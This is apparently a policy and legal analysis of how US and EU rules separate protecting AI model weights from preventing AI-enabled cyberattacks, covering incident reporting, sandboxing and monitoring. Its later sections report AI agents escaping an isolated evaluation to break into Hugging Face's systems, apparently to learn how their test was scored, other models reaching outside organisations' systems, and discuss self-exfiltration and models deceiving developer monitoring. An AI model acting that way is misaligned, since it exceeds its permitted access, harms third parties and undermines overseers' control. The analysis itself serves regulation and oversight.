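The August pause was the step that protected the model, though it probably protected outsiders too. The stricter requirements made the weights harder to steal if they limited which employees and machines could reach Astra, and they protected outsiders if they limited what Astra itself could reach. OpenAI was clearly concerned about containment, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. "Strengthened security requirements" could describe either measure, so a regulator would have to ask what the requirements contained before counting them towards a particular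 duty.

OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, makes the second purpose more explicit. It says that during research the company relied on "security and sandboxing to restrict what [the models] can access and do". A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software. OpenAI also uses virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models regularly try to escape so that OpenAI can find weaknesses in the system.

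OpenAI could reasonably claim that isolating a cluster from the internet serves both duties, even though it describes the measure as containment. Isolation makes it harder to attack a hospital from the cluster and harder to smuggle out the model's weights. OpenAI would still need other protections against an engineer with legitimate access to the weights.

The new monitoring mainly protects outsiders. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment where they use tools. This could also catch a model that tries to copy itself out. Constantin put the monitoring's compute overhead at about 20%, so preventing attacks can substantially burden the developer as well as inconvenience legitimate users.

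OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A delay like this keeps customers from misusing a model, but it doesn't reduce the need to guard the weights, which are still on the company's servers and could be stolen.

### Clear and unclear wording

The word "secure" is often ambiguous, even in careful documents. OpenAI opened its November account by writing that "our ability to understand, align, and secure them must stay ahead" of models' growing abilities. Securing a model could mean protecting its weights or containing the model itself. The introduction doesn't make clear which OpenAI meant, but the later passage on sandboxing suggests that it was mainly containment.

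Anthropic's older plans contain a similar slip. In October 2024, Anthropic divided its planned protections into "Deployment Safeguards" and "Security Safeguards". The security list included fake model weights as bait for intruders and a rule that more than one person must approve access to the real ones. But Anthropic also wrote, under "Deployment Safeguards", that it was developing different levels of customer access "to balance security concerns with the need for flexibility", and those concerns were about what customers might do with the model. Both lists also contained "access controls", which applied to customers in the deployment list and to employees in the security list.

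Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes both duties but treats protecting the model as part of preventing misuse. According to its abstract, the ASL-3 standard aims to prevent misuse by making models "harder to use for catastrophic harm" and by protecting their weights from theft. This covers thieves who want to launch attacks, but not spies who only want to build a rival product.

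The Frontier Model Forum describes technical misuse safeguards as ways to "prevent users from eliciting information, actions, or assistance" for harmful cyberattacks, which clearly concerns misuse of a model rather than theft of it. But it also wrote that experts in red-team exercises test models "to assess potential security vulnerabilities and offensive capabilities". That phrase covers both weaknesses in the model and its ability to harm others. The same experts may look for both, but a company needs to record the findings separately if it wants to show how it met each duty.

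Developers don't always agree on how to categorize jailbreak prevention. The Forum grouped it with protecting models, whereas Anthropic treats it as part of preventing misuse. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, partly so that developers and governments can discuss the risks in consistent terms. It also invites researchers to report possible "cyber jailbreaks", a label that makes the purpose of the reports clearer than a request for security flaws would.

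OpenAI also uses "cyber" to market a skill it offers customers. Its newsroom page *Safety* lists a product called GPT-6 Cyber, announced on November 5, 2026, with a subtitle about "aligned cybersecurity agents". The word here does not refer to how OpenAI protects its model weights.

The broadest use of "security" comes from the Forum's executive director. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Meserole (2026) discussed attacks that use AI, the distillation of models, and the protection of AI agents from attackers. Each of these passages is clear, but he also described existing standards as a foundation for "managing AI-related security risks", citing as examples both guidance on securing agents and efforts to standardise developers' frameworks. That sentence doesn't specify which risks he meant, so a legislator would have to clarify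 this before turning it into a rule.

Meserole did have a reason to discuss these subjects together. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If a rival then releases the new model openly, criminals can use it and the original developer cannot stop them by closing their accounts. The result resembles a theft of the weights, but a framework that covers only the security of the developer's stored files would not address it.

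## How do legal summaries and commentary mix the two duties?

Compliance staff at a frontier developer may read a law firm's alert about a new law before the law itself, and some will read only the alert. Some summaries of the American and European rules state both duties correctly. Others mention "cybersecurity practices" without explaining what a developer has to secure, and a few attribute the requirements of one duty to the other. The examples below are illustrative and don't show how common the confusion is. Several are accurate in one passage and imprecise in another, which could mislead someone who reads only the headline.

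### Summaries that state both duties

The law firm Mayer Brown published *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) two days after California's governor signed the bill. The alert follows the statute closely. It lists all ten subjects of the frontier AI framework and keeps thresholds and mitigations in separate items from the protection of "unreleased model weights", so an officer could use the list to plan for both duties.

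Mayer Brown left the word "storage" out of its definition of catastrophic risk, so a reader would miss one connection between the two duties, which is that careless storage of a dangerous model might itself count as a catastrophic risk.

The law firm Davis Polk kept the word "storage" in its alert on New York's RAISE Act. The alert's introduction mentions only "mitigations and cybersecurity practices", but a later list includes securing unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The short phrase does not mislead readers who reach the list, because the full clause is there.

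Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) has the reverse order. The overview correctly mentions "unreleased model weights", while a later bullet describes how a developer "secures model weights against unauthorized access or modification". That bullet differs from the statute in two ways:

- It drops "unreleased". A company that publishes its weights might waste time on a plan to protect files that anyone can download.
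- It replaces "transfer" with "access". The engineer whom the foreign officer bribed had permission to open the weights, but not to copy them to a server abroad. A plan that dealt only with unauthorised access could miss him.

An experienced security team would probably think of the engineer anyway. The change matters more if a lawyer uses the bullet as a checklist to decide whether the company's framework is complete.

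The same firm, Latham & Watkins, was more precise about President Trump's June 2026 order. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes the order as "focused on cyber risks stemming from frontier AI" and explains that the federal definition of a covered model may depend on hacking ability rather than computing power. It treats protection of the model separately, noting that many developers will want to know the limits on government access to their weights before they take part. An officer who relied on this alert would understand that the government wants to measure models' hacking ability and also has to protect the models themselves.

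### "Cybersecurity practices" with nothing to secure

The law firm ZwillGen covers the framework in one sentence of *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), writing that developers must detail how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, "implement cybersecurity practices", and set up internal governance controls. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also lists "cybersecurity practices" among the framework's contents.

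Neither phrase is wrong, because SB 53 itself uses the words "cybersecurity practices" and a summary has to leave something out. Both organisations left out the rest of the clause, which is about securing unreleased weights. An officer who reads only the short version might paste in the company's general security policy, which covers email and payroll, and never mention the weights. She might also file the results of the model's hacking tests under this heading because they are about "cyber". She would find the mistake as soon as she opened the statute, so the short version is good enough for someone who uses it only to decide what to read next.

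Summaries of the EU rules have the same gap. Hogan Lovells' one-page chart, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), lists "Adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but omits what Article 55 requires developers to protect, which is the model and its physical infrastructure. The chart still keeps the two duties apart, because it lists adversarial testing and systemic risk assessment separately. Latham & Watkins' alert on the June order shortens the European duty further, to "cybersecurity".

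Summaries also shorten the rules on redaction. SB 53 allows redactions to protect "the frontier developer's cybersecurity", but Mayer Brown, ZwillGen and the Future of Privacy Forum all wrote just "cybersecurity", as did Davis Polk about New York's matching provision. An officer who reads these summaries might conclude that she can cite cybersecurity to redact information about how well her company's model writes exploits. She would usually need a different ground, such as public safety.

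Data Privacy and Security Insider's summary *AI at the Frontier* (2025) says that a large developer's framework "may include" cybersecurity practices, risk thresholds and mitigation strategies, but SB 53 requires all three. An officer who took "may" literally could treat both duties as optional.

### Definitions that change a duty's reach

The larger problems in these summaries are in their definitions, where a few missing words can add or remove whole categories of events.

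Under SB 53, an unsupervised cyberattack is a catastrophic risk only if it could also cause harm on a very large scale. The Future of Privacy Forum listed the harm and the attack as alternatives, joined by "or". On that reading, an AI agent that took one shop's website offline would be a catastrophic risk. If the officer followed this reading, she would set her company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability much too low. The low threshold would cost money and might delay a harmless model, but it wouldn't break the law.

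Data Privacy and Security Insider kept the definition's casualty and billion-dollar thresholds but replaced the list of things the model must do with "through misuse or malfunction". That wording is closer to the legislature's finding about "malicious uses and malfunctions" than to the definition. The criminal who attacked the hospital misused a model, so an officer reading this summary would assume that a large enough attack of his kind was covered. SB 53's item on cyberattacks doesn't cover it, because he directed the attack himself.

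The Future of Privacy Forum made the opposite mistake in summarising California's definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state. The statute's first category, as AGORA reproduces it, is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury". The Forum described this as "unauthorized tampering with a model that causes serious harm". Tampering includes planting a backdoor, but most readers wouldn't take it to include copying the weights without changing them.

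ZwillGen left out the category. In its account, a critical safety incident is always something the model does, whether the model causes serious harm or only creates a material risk of it, so a bribed engineer copying the weights would not count. If the stolen copy later helped to kill someone, the officer might still report the death because of what the copy did. But she would have designed her reporting procedure around the model's conduct, and might not have told the team that guards the weights that a theft could be reportable. She would also report too many near misses, because ZwillGen's account includes material risk, while two of the statute's four categories require death or bodily injury and a third requires actual harm.

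### When one duty gets the other's content

EY, the accounting and consulting firm, described the EU's cybersecurity duty in a July 2025 alert as measures "to protect against misuse, manipulation, or unintended behaviours". It labelled these measures "Adversarial robustness and cybersecurity" and did not mention weights or servers. Misuse and unintended behaviour mainly fall under points (a) and (b) of Article 55, while point (d) is about protecting the model.

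An officer who relied on EY's alert would spend her cybersecurity budget on filters, refusal training and jailbreak tests. These are useful, and the Act requires similar measures elsewhere. But she could complete the alert's list without encrypting the weights or checking who can copy them, and the foreign officer's scheme would work as well as before.

EY's description is partly defensible. "Manipulation" could mean tampering with the model, and the Act's recital 115 lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things to consider in cybersecurity protection. But most of the recital's list concerns leaks, intrusions and theft, which EY's description barely covers.

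HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, misdescribed another part of the EU rules. Its article *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, by Booth and Woolslayer, lists "frequent red teaming" among the code's requirements and explains it as "uncovering model weaknesses before they can be exploited". The code does require adversarial tests of models, but it calls for frequent red-teaming in its security appendix, to find gaps in the developer's network and physical defences.

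*EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*, an article in *Security Management*, a trade magazine for security professionals, described that purpose correctly. An officer who followed Booth and Woolslayer might hire experts to get the model to write ransomware and then mark red-teaming as done in both parts of the code, even though nobody had tried to gain access to the model's weights.

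The Security Management article has a different weakness. It covers the protection of the model in detail, down to separate guest wifi and policies on removable drives, but it never mentions cyber offence. Its only examples of systemic risk are weapons and loss of control. The officer would get a good checklist for protecting the weights, but would not learn that she also had to test how well the model can hack. Developers who wrote frameworks for the EU rules could hardly overlook this duty. One such document, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), lists cyber offence first among its four primary risk categories.

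### The June 2026 order in headlines and news reports

The shortest example of mixing the two duties is in a teaser on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles. The article itself, Wiley Rein's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models And Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), correctly refers to vulnerabilities "that may be identified by new frontier AI models", but the teaser refers to "cybersecurity vulnerabilities in frontier AI models". The article's wording means that a model finds flaws in other software, such as the hospital's remote-login software, while the teaser's wording means that the model itself has the flaws. An officer who saw only the teaser might have her company's model searched for flaws, when the executive order is mainly about flaws in other software.

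Reuters made a more consequential mistake on the day of the signing. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil (2026), in *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security*, cited the order's text and reported that it directs agencies to "develop cybersecurity standards for advanced AI models". The version on the White House website contains no such instruction. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and mentions cybersecurity for the models only as a condition of the government's access to them. The directives it requests from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, concern the government's own systems and other organisations' access to defensive tools.

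The House Republican Policy Committee's explainer opens with almost the same claim, about "cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks for advanced AI systems", but later describes the capability benchmark accurately. Perhaps "benchmark" became "standard" when someone condensed the order, since the two words are close in everyday speech. The difference matters because an officer deciding how to protect her company's weights might wait for a federal standard that the order doesn't provide for.

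Short news reports can get this right. The Washington Times (2026) explained on the same day that covered frontier models are those that "meet a certain threshold of advanced cyber capability".

Some summaries seem to confuse the two duties only because of how they are titled. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, written by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, has a headline that suggests a rule about guarding models, though the order itself uses the heading "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". The body of the article describes the capability benchmark correctly and lists the protections for models under government review separately. An officer who read only the headline might forward the alert to the team that guards the weights, but the body would not mislead her about either duty.

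Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* also repeats the order's heading and then explains the test correctly. The law firm Covington was a little less precise when it wrote that the order will establish a framework for "secure development of frontier AI models", because the framework covers early access and release. But that is one phrase in an alert written mostly for companies that might suffer an AI-assisted attack, which advises them to patch faster, check their suppliers and rehearse their response. The hospital could use this advice, but the developer whose model attacked it would learn very little from the alert about its own duties.

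### Wording that avoids the problem

The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* distinguished "cyber security risks to AI" from risks "that stem from AI". This wording works well in a careful document, but the Mondaq teaser shows how easily a preposition gets lost when someone shortens the text. It is safer to name the attacker and the thing that needs protection. Levi and colleagues did this when they suggested that companies make sure neither insiders nor outsiders can use their AI systems to access data or systems without authorisation.

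Writers can keep the word "cybersecurity" as long as they say whose security they mean. The table lists replacements for some of the vaguer phrases.

| Provision | Vague wording | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Weights clause in the state laws | "Cybersecurity practices" | How the developer stops employees and outsiders from copying or altering its unreleased weights without permission |
| Cyberattacks in the state laws | "Misuse or malfunction" | How the developer assesses and reduces the risk that its model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
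| Redaction in the state laws | "To protect cybersecurity" | To keep attackers out of the developer's own systems |
| Article 55(1)(a) and (b) of the EU AI Act | "Adversarial testing" and "risk mitigation" | Testing whether the model could carry out or enable large-scale attacks on other people's computers, and reducing that risk |
| Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act | "Adequate cybersecurity" | Protecting the model and its physical infrastructure from thieves, intruders and saboteurs |
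| Section 3 of the June 2026 order | "Frontier model security" | Measuring how well models can attack computers, and inviting developers to give the government early access to the most capable ones |

A headline has less room, but it could still describe the June order as "hacking tests for AI models" and the clause on model weights as "protecting AI models from theft."

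## Which duty does a jailbreak, a theft or an escaped agent engage?

A theft of model weights engages the model-security duty, and a jailbreak that leads to an attack engages the cyber-offence duty. When a developer's own agent escapes from a test and attacks another company, the cyber-offence duty matters most, though the escape may also reveal weak security. Reporting requirements are a separate matter. California requires developers to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury, while the EU's code of practice puts thefts and cyberattacks in one category with a five-day reporting deadline.

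### California's injury condition

SB 53 requires frontier developers, including those too small to need a published framework, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition, in AGORA's copy of the law, has four items:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury";
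- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the item on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. It doesn't apply to evaluations that a developer designed to elicit deception.

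A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the item on weights clearly concerns model security, and the injury condition makes it very narrow. Suppose the company from section 1 discovers within an hour that its engineer has copied the weights to the foreign officer's server. It doesn't have to report the theft to California, because no one has been injured. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. The company would have to report if the officer's agency later used the copy to attack a hospital and a patient died. That report would come after the harm, and the company might never learn that the attackers had used its model.

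The rule also fits poorly with the legislature's own finding that timely reporting is essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A capable model in the hands of a hostile intelligence agency is surely such a risk. The injury condition spares the state many reports about suspicious logins, but covering only confirmed thefts would have done the same.

### New York's broader rule and its repeal

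The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 could have covered the theft as soon as it happened. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Act's "safety incidents" included unauthorised disclosure of the weights, unauthorised use of the model, autonomous action that no user had requested, and a critical failure of controls, if the event increased the risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain crimes that a model committed or enabled.

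A theft would have qualified only if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of the increased risk, according to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, so a developer might not have had to report the theft of a model with little dangerous ability.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed this rule. It repealed the whole article and replaced it with California's four items, including the injury condition for stolen weights. A compliance officer who relies on a law firm's alert from the previous winter could therefore wrongly believe that New York still requires a report of a harmless theft.

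New York kept its shorter deadline, so a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York may therefore receive a report 12 days before California does, but neither state requires one for a theft that hasn't hurt anyone. New York's rule could still change, because its new AI office may impose additional reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

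### Europe's five-day deadline for thefts and attacks

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

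The European Commission's code of practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Named in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks" | 5 days | No |
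| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

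The five-day category covers both duties, since exfiltration is a failure to protect the model and a cyberattack harms someone else. Combining them probably does little damage, although it looks like the confusion in other documents. Both kinds of event call for a fast response, and the report must identify the victim, the chain of events and the root cause. An official who reads it will soon see whether someone stole the model or used it for an attack.

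The gap between this category and the Act is a bigger problem. The code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so a breach presumably has to meet the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) before any deadline applies. On this narrow reading, the category only shortens the deadline. A cyberattack that seriously damages property would have to be reported within five days instead of fifteen, and a theft with no known harm might not have to be reported at all.

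A lawyer could plausibly argue that stealing weights is itself serious harm to property. But the developer still has its own copy, and copying a stored file is hard to describe as an incident of an "AI system".

The broader reading treats exfiltration and cyberattacks as serious incidents in their own right. The code supports this reading because it must be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and because it names exfiltration without requiring any injury. But the narrow reading has a firmer basis in the text, because a voluntary code cannot add to the Act's definition. A cautious developer would probably report the theft anyway, since under the code reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

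The AI Office could still learn of a theft that falls outside the definition. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The developer doesn't have to file an incident report for a near miss. But if the near miss materially undermines the developer's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer must update its report on that model and give the AI Office the new version.

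### Six events under each text

The next table applies these rules to six events. The column for New York's original law lists the type of event that seems to fit, but the developer would have had to report the event only if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The EU entries apply only if the event also meets the Act's definition of a serious incident.

| Event | Duty mainly engaged | California, and New York as amended | New York as signed in 2025 | EU code |
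|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no known harm | Model-security | No report | Disclosure of weights | 5 days |
| Jailbreak used for hacking | Cyber-offence | Usually no report | Failed safeguards or improper use | 5 days for a serious breach, 2 if it cripples critical infrastructure |
| Hosted model used through stolen credentials | Model-security for the access, cyber-offence for any attack | No report of the access alone | Unauthorised use | 5 days if the breach is serious |
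| Distillation | Neither, in most cases | No report | Unauthorised use, at most | Probably no report |
| Self-exfiltration | Model-security, and cyber-offence if the copy could attack others | Report if there is qualifying deception or an injury | Disclosure of weights or autonomous action | 5 days |
| Test agent attacks a third party | Cyber-offence | Report only after a catastrophe, an injury or qualifying deception | Autonomous action or failed controls | 5 days for a serious breach |

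### Jailbreaks and stolen passwords

Suppose the criminal who attacked the hospital first had to jailbreak the model. He never had access to its weights, and he directed the attack himself, so California's items on weights and catastrophic risk don't apply. If a patient died, the state might argue that the developer had lost control of its model, a phrase SB 53 doesn't define. The argument seems weak, because the model was doing what its user told it to do. The definition of catastrophic risk does mention a model evading the control of its "developer or user", but here the user evaded the developer's rules.

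The EU code treats the jailbreak as a cause of the incident, not the incident itself. The developer's report must include a root-cause analysis covering the attacker's inputs and any circumvented safeguards. A researcher who finds the same jailbreak and tells the developer has caused no serious incident, although recital 115 of the Act lists circumvented safeguards under cybersecurity.

Stolen credentials are harder to classify because the result depends on whose they are. An engineer's password might give an intruder access to the stored weights, which he could then try to steal. A customer's password only lets him send requests to the model as the customer would. California's item on weights doesn't cover that, since he can't read or copy the weights.

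A customer's password can still be valuable, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, only to vetted users (section 5). Someone who stole a vetted user's password would get past both the login and the vetting. The EU code classes this kind of staged access as a safety mitigation and multi-factor authentication on the developer's network as a security mitigation. Its security commitment covers "unauthorised access" in general, but the detailed measures mostly protect the weights and the developer's network, so it is unclear how far they extend to customers' accounts.

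If the intruder uses the account to attack a hospital, the developer should examine both failures, because a stronger login would have kept him out and a filter might have stopped the attack.

### Copying a model through its answers

Neither duty covers distillation well, although people call it theft. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a hosted model's answers. SB 53's framework item on weights covers "unauthorized modification or transfer", and distillation involves neither, so a developer could fully meet that item and still lose much of the model's value.

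The EU code comes slightly closer. Its definition of exfiltration covers a model's weights "or associated assets", which might include more than the weights. But the assets must also come "from their secure storage", and the provider of a hosted model deliberately sends its answers to customers. The code's most relevant security measure is a limit on how fast a model can produce output. This would slow the rival down, but its stated purpose is to protect the model's parameters from exfiltration.

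A developer could argue that distillation is "model theft", a term the code's security commitment uses but doesn't define. If regulators accepted this, the duty would extend to watching customers for unusual patterns of harmless questions. That reading seems too broad, because the detailed measures are all meant to keep people away from the weights and the machines that hold them.

New York's original law counted a model distilled from a larger one as a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to Alston & Bird. This would have regulated the new model's developer but not protected the larger model. The amended definition omits this provision.

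Distillation can still matter for the cyber-offence duty, because the rival's model may have hacking skills but no safeguards. The original developer can consider this when deciding how closely to monitor heavy users.

### Why the EU code treats a model as an insider

The EU code's definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive company resources. A model has no employment contract and can't take a bribe, but it can pose the same danger as a bribed engineer, because an insider who already has access doesn't have to break through the company's outer defences.

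A model can be in a similar position. It runs on machines that hold its weights, and a developer that uses it for programming or research may also give it passwords, tools and permission to run code. A firewall that keeps outsiders out may do little to stop a program that starts inside.

The two kinds of insider need different controls, such as background checks for people and sandboxes for models. The code also lists sabotage by models as an insider threat, so the category is broader than self-exfiltration.

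The word "hostile" is awkward here, since a model might copy itself without the engineer's greed, because its training taught it that this helps to complete tasks. But the same definition includes accidental leaks, so a developer probably can't avoid this part of the code by arguing that its model meant no harm.

California's definition oddly treats self-exfiltration differently depending on whether the model uses deception, although the weights leave the company either way. If a model falsifies its activity logs to hide that it is copying its weights, the item on deception may apply immediately, provided that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model openly sends its weights out through an unguarded connection, there is no deception, and the developer has nothing to report until someone is injured.

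This difference is reasonable in one respect, since a model that deceives its developer is harder to control in future, whatever happens to this copy. But the openly copied weights could be just as dangerous. The EU code's definition of exfiltration is better here because it covers copying "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor", with or without deception.

### The breaches of July 2026

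The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, began during an internal OpenAI evaluation on July 9, 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Its agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hardwareluxx reported that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but METR, which investigated the incident, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents.

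The evaluation used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI ran them without the usual safeguards to find the limits of their hacking ability, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The company described the test environment as highly isolated.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had accessed the production systems of outside organisations. These models were also supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30.

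Both companies told the European Commission before they went public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A Commission spokesman confirmed on July 23 that OpenAI had sent a notification. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its August 2026 technical report. If the code's five-day deadline ran from that date, OpenAI met it.

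Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The title of Hennis (2026), *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests otherwise. Of the harms in Article 3(49), serious harm to property seems the most likely to apply, since the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

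The companies could also argue that the incidents fall under the Act's general exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx reported that experts therefore doubted whether the Act covers them, but a Commission official took the view that it can apply when a model breaks out of a test environment and affects the EU market. The exemption looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Swissinfo describes only the other model as pre-release. Under the code, versions with few or no safeguards also count as part of the same model, so OpenAI couldn't easily argue that the version in the test was a different model.

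The Commission has not announced that either company broke the rules, and no public decision assigns the incidents to one duty. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was investigating both companies. Hardwareluxx described the step as a request for information about security, external evaluations and monitoring of model use, which would cover both duties.

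### Smaller incidents that OpenAI did not report

A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI did not file a formal report about an earlier incident. Independent researchers had revealed in September that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI answered that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

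If OpenAI is right, there may have been no serious incident. If the researchers are right but the attempt failed, the attempt could be a near miss, which doesn't require an incident report. OpenAI also didn't report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" fairly narrowly, and noted that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be.

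California's rules probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. No account of it describes deaths, injuries or damage near a billion dollars, so only the item on deception could apply. It would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than just broken through its barriers, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations might not cover such deception, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff.

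Outsiders can't check whether either company filed a report in California, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. Large developers must regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An escape like the one in July might appear in those summaries as evidence about future risk, even if it doesn't count as an incident.

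New York's original law might well have required a report of an event like this within 72 hours, because agents had acted autonomously and the controls had failed. The amended law should lead to the same result as California's.

### Which duty does failed containment breach?

The July breaches were mainly failures to prevent attacks on others. The victims were outside organisations, and these accounts don't indicate that a thief, or the models themselves, took any weights from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for its test, so the isolated environment was one of the few remaining protections for everyone else.

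Under the EU code, a developer can count a sandbox as both a security and a safety mitigation. The code lists sandboxes as a security mitigation specifically to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out, but a sandbox can also keep a model's attacks from reaching outsiders. The code's examples of safety mitigations don't mention sandboxes, but the list is open-ended. A developer that counts its sandbox as both would have to describe, in its report on the model, how well the sandbox protects outsiders as well as the weights.

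OpenAI's incident is still relevant to model security. An agent that can reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment might also have sent out its own weights, if it had access to them. A regulator would have good reason to ask OpenAI whether this was possible. If it wasn't, for instance because the weights were on separate machines that the agents couldn't access, the breach would be little evidence of how well the company guards them.

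One could also argue that the breaches engaged neither duty. The code is concerned with large-scale attacks, so a break-in at one company may be too small to count as cyber offence. Escaped agents fit at least as well under loss of control, another risk developers must always consider. But the code doesn't require an event to fall under only one risk. A developer that learns its agents will attack real companies during a test has learned something about both risks, and must take it into account when it next assesses the model. The argument that neither duty was engaged is stronger under California law, because the damage was far below its threshold for a catastrophe.

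Anthropic's incidents more clearly engage the cyber-offence duty. Its models didn't have to break out of containment, because a mistake had left internet access open. Better protection of the weights would not have helped the three organisations, but checking the network settings before each test might have.

The EU code has no specific rule requiring such a check. Under its provisions on evaluations, developers are to consider the risks "to model security" when they give testers deep access to a model, but the provisions don't mention the risk to bystanders. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into would have to rely on the code's general rule that a developer may use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. That rule covers a developer's own use of its model, but the developer decides what counts as a safe test.

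## Which models and developers does each duty reach?

The cyber-offence duty generally covers more models than the model-security duty. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer has to protect them, but it still has to consider how people could use the model for attacks. Under the EU code, a developer can also stop protecting an unpublished model once somebody else publishes a better one. Company size matters mainly in California, where smaller developers don't have to write a plan for either duty.

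### Thresholds for computing power and revenue

SB 53 applies to foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications) to train. A company that uses this much computing power on a model is a "frontier developer". According to the text in AGORA, the company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

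Only large developers have to write the framework that contains both cyber duties. A start-up that has raised billions but has little revenue could therefore train an extremely capable model without publishing a plan to prevent attacks or protect the weights. If a large company controls the start-up, the group's combined revenue counts.

Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each model they deploy, covering matters such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. A small developer would therefore have to tell the state about a theft of weights that led to someone's death, even though the state does not require it to plan against theft.

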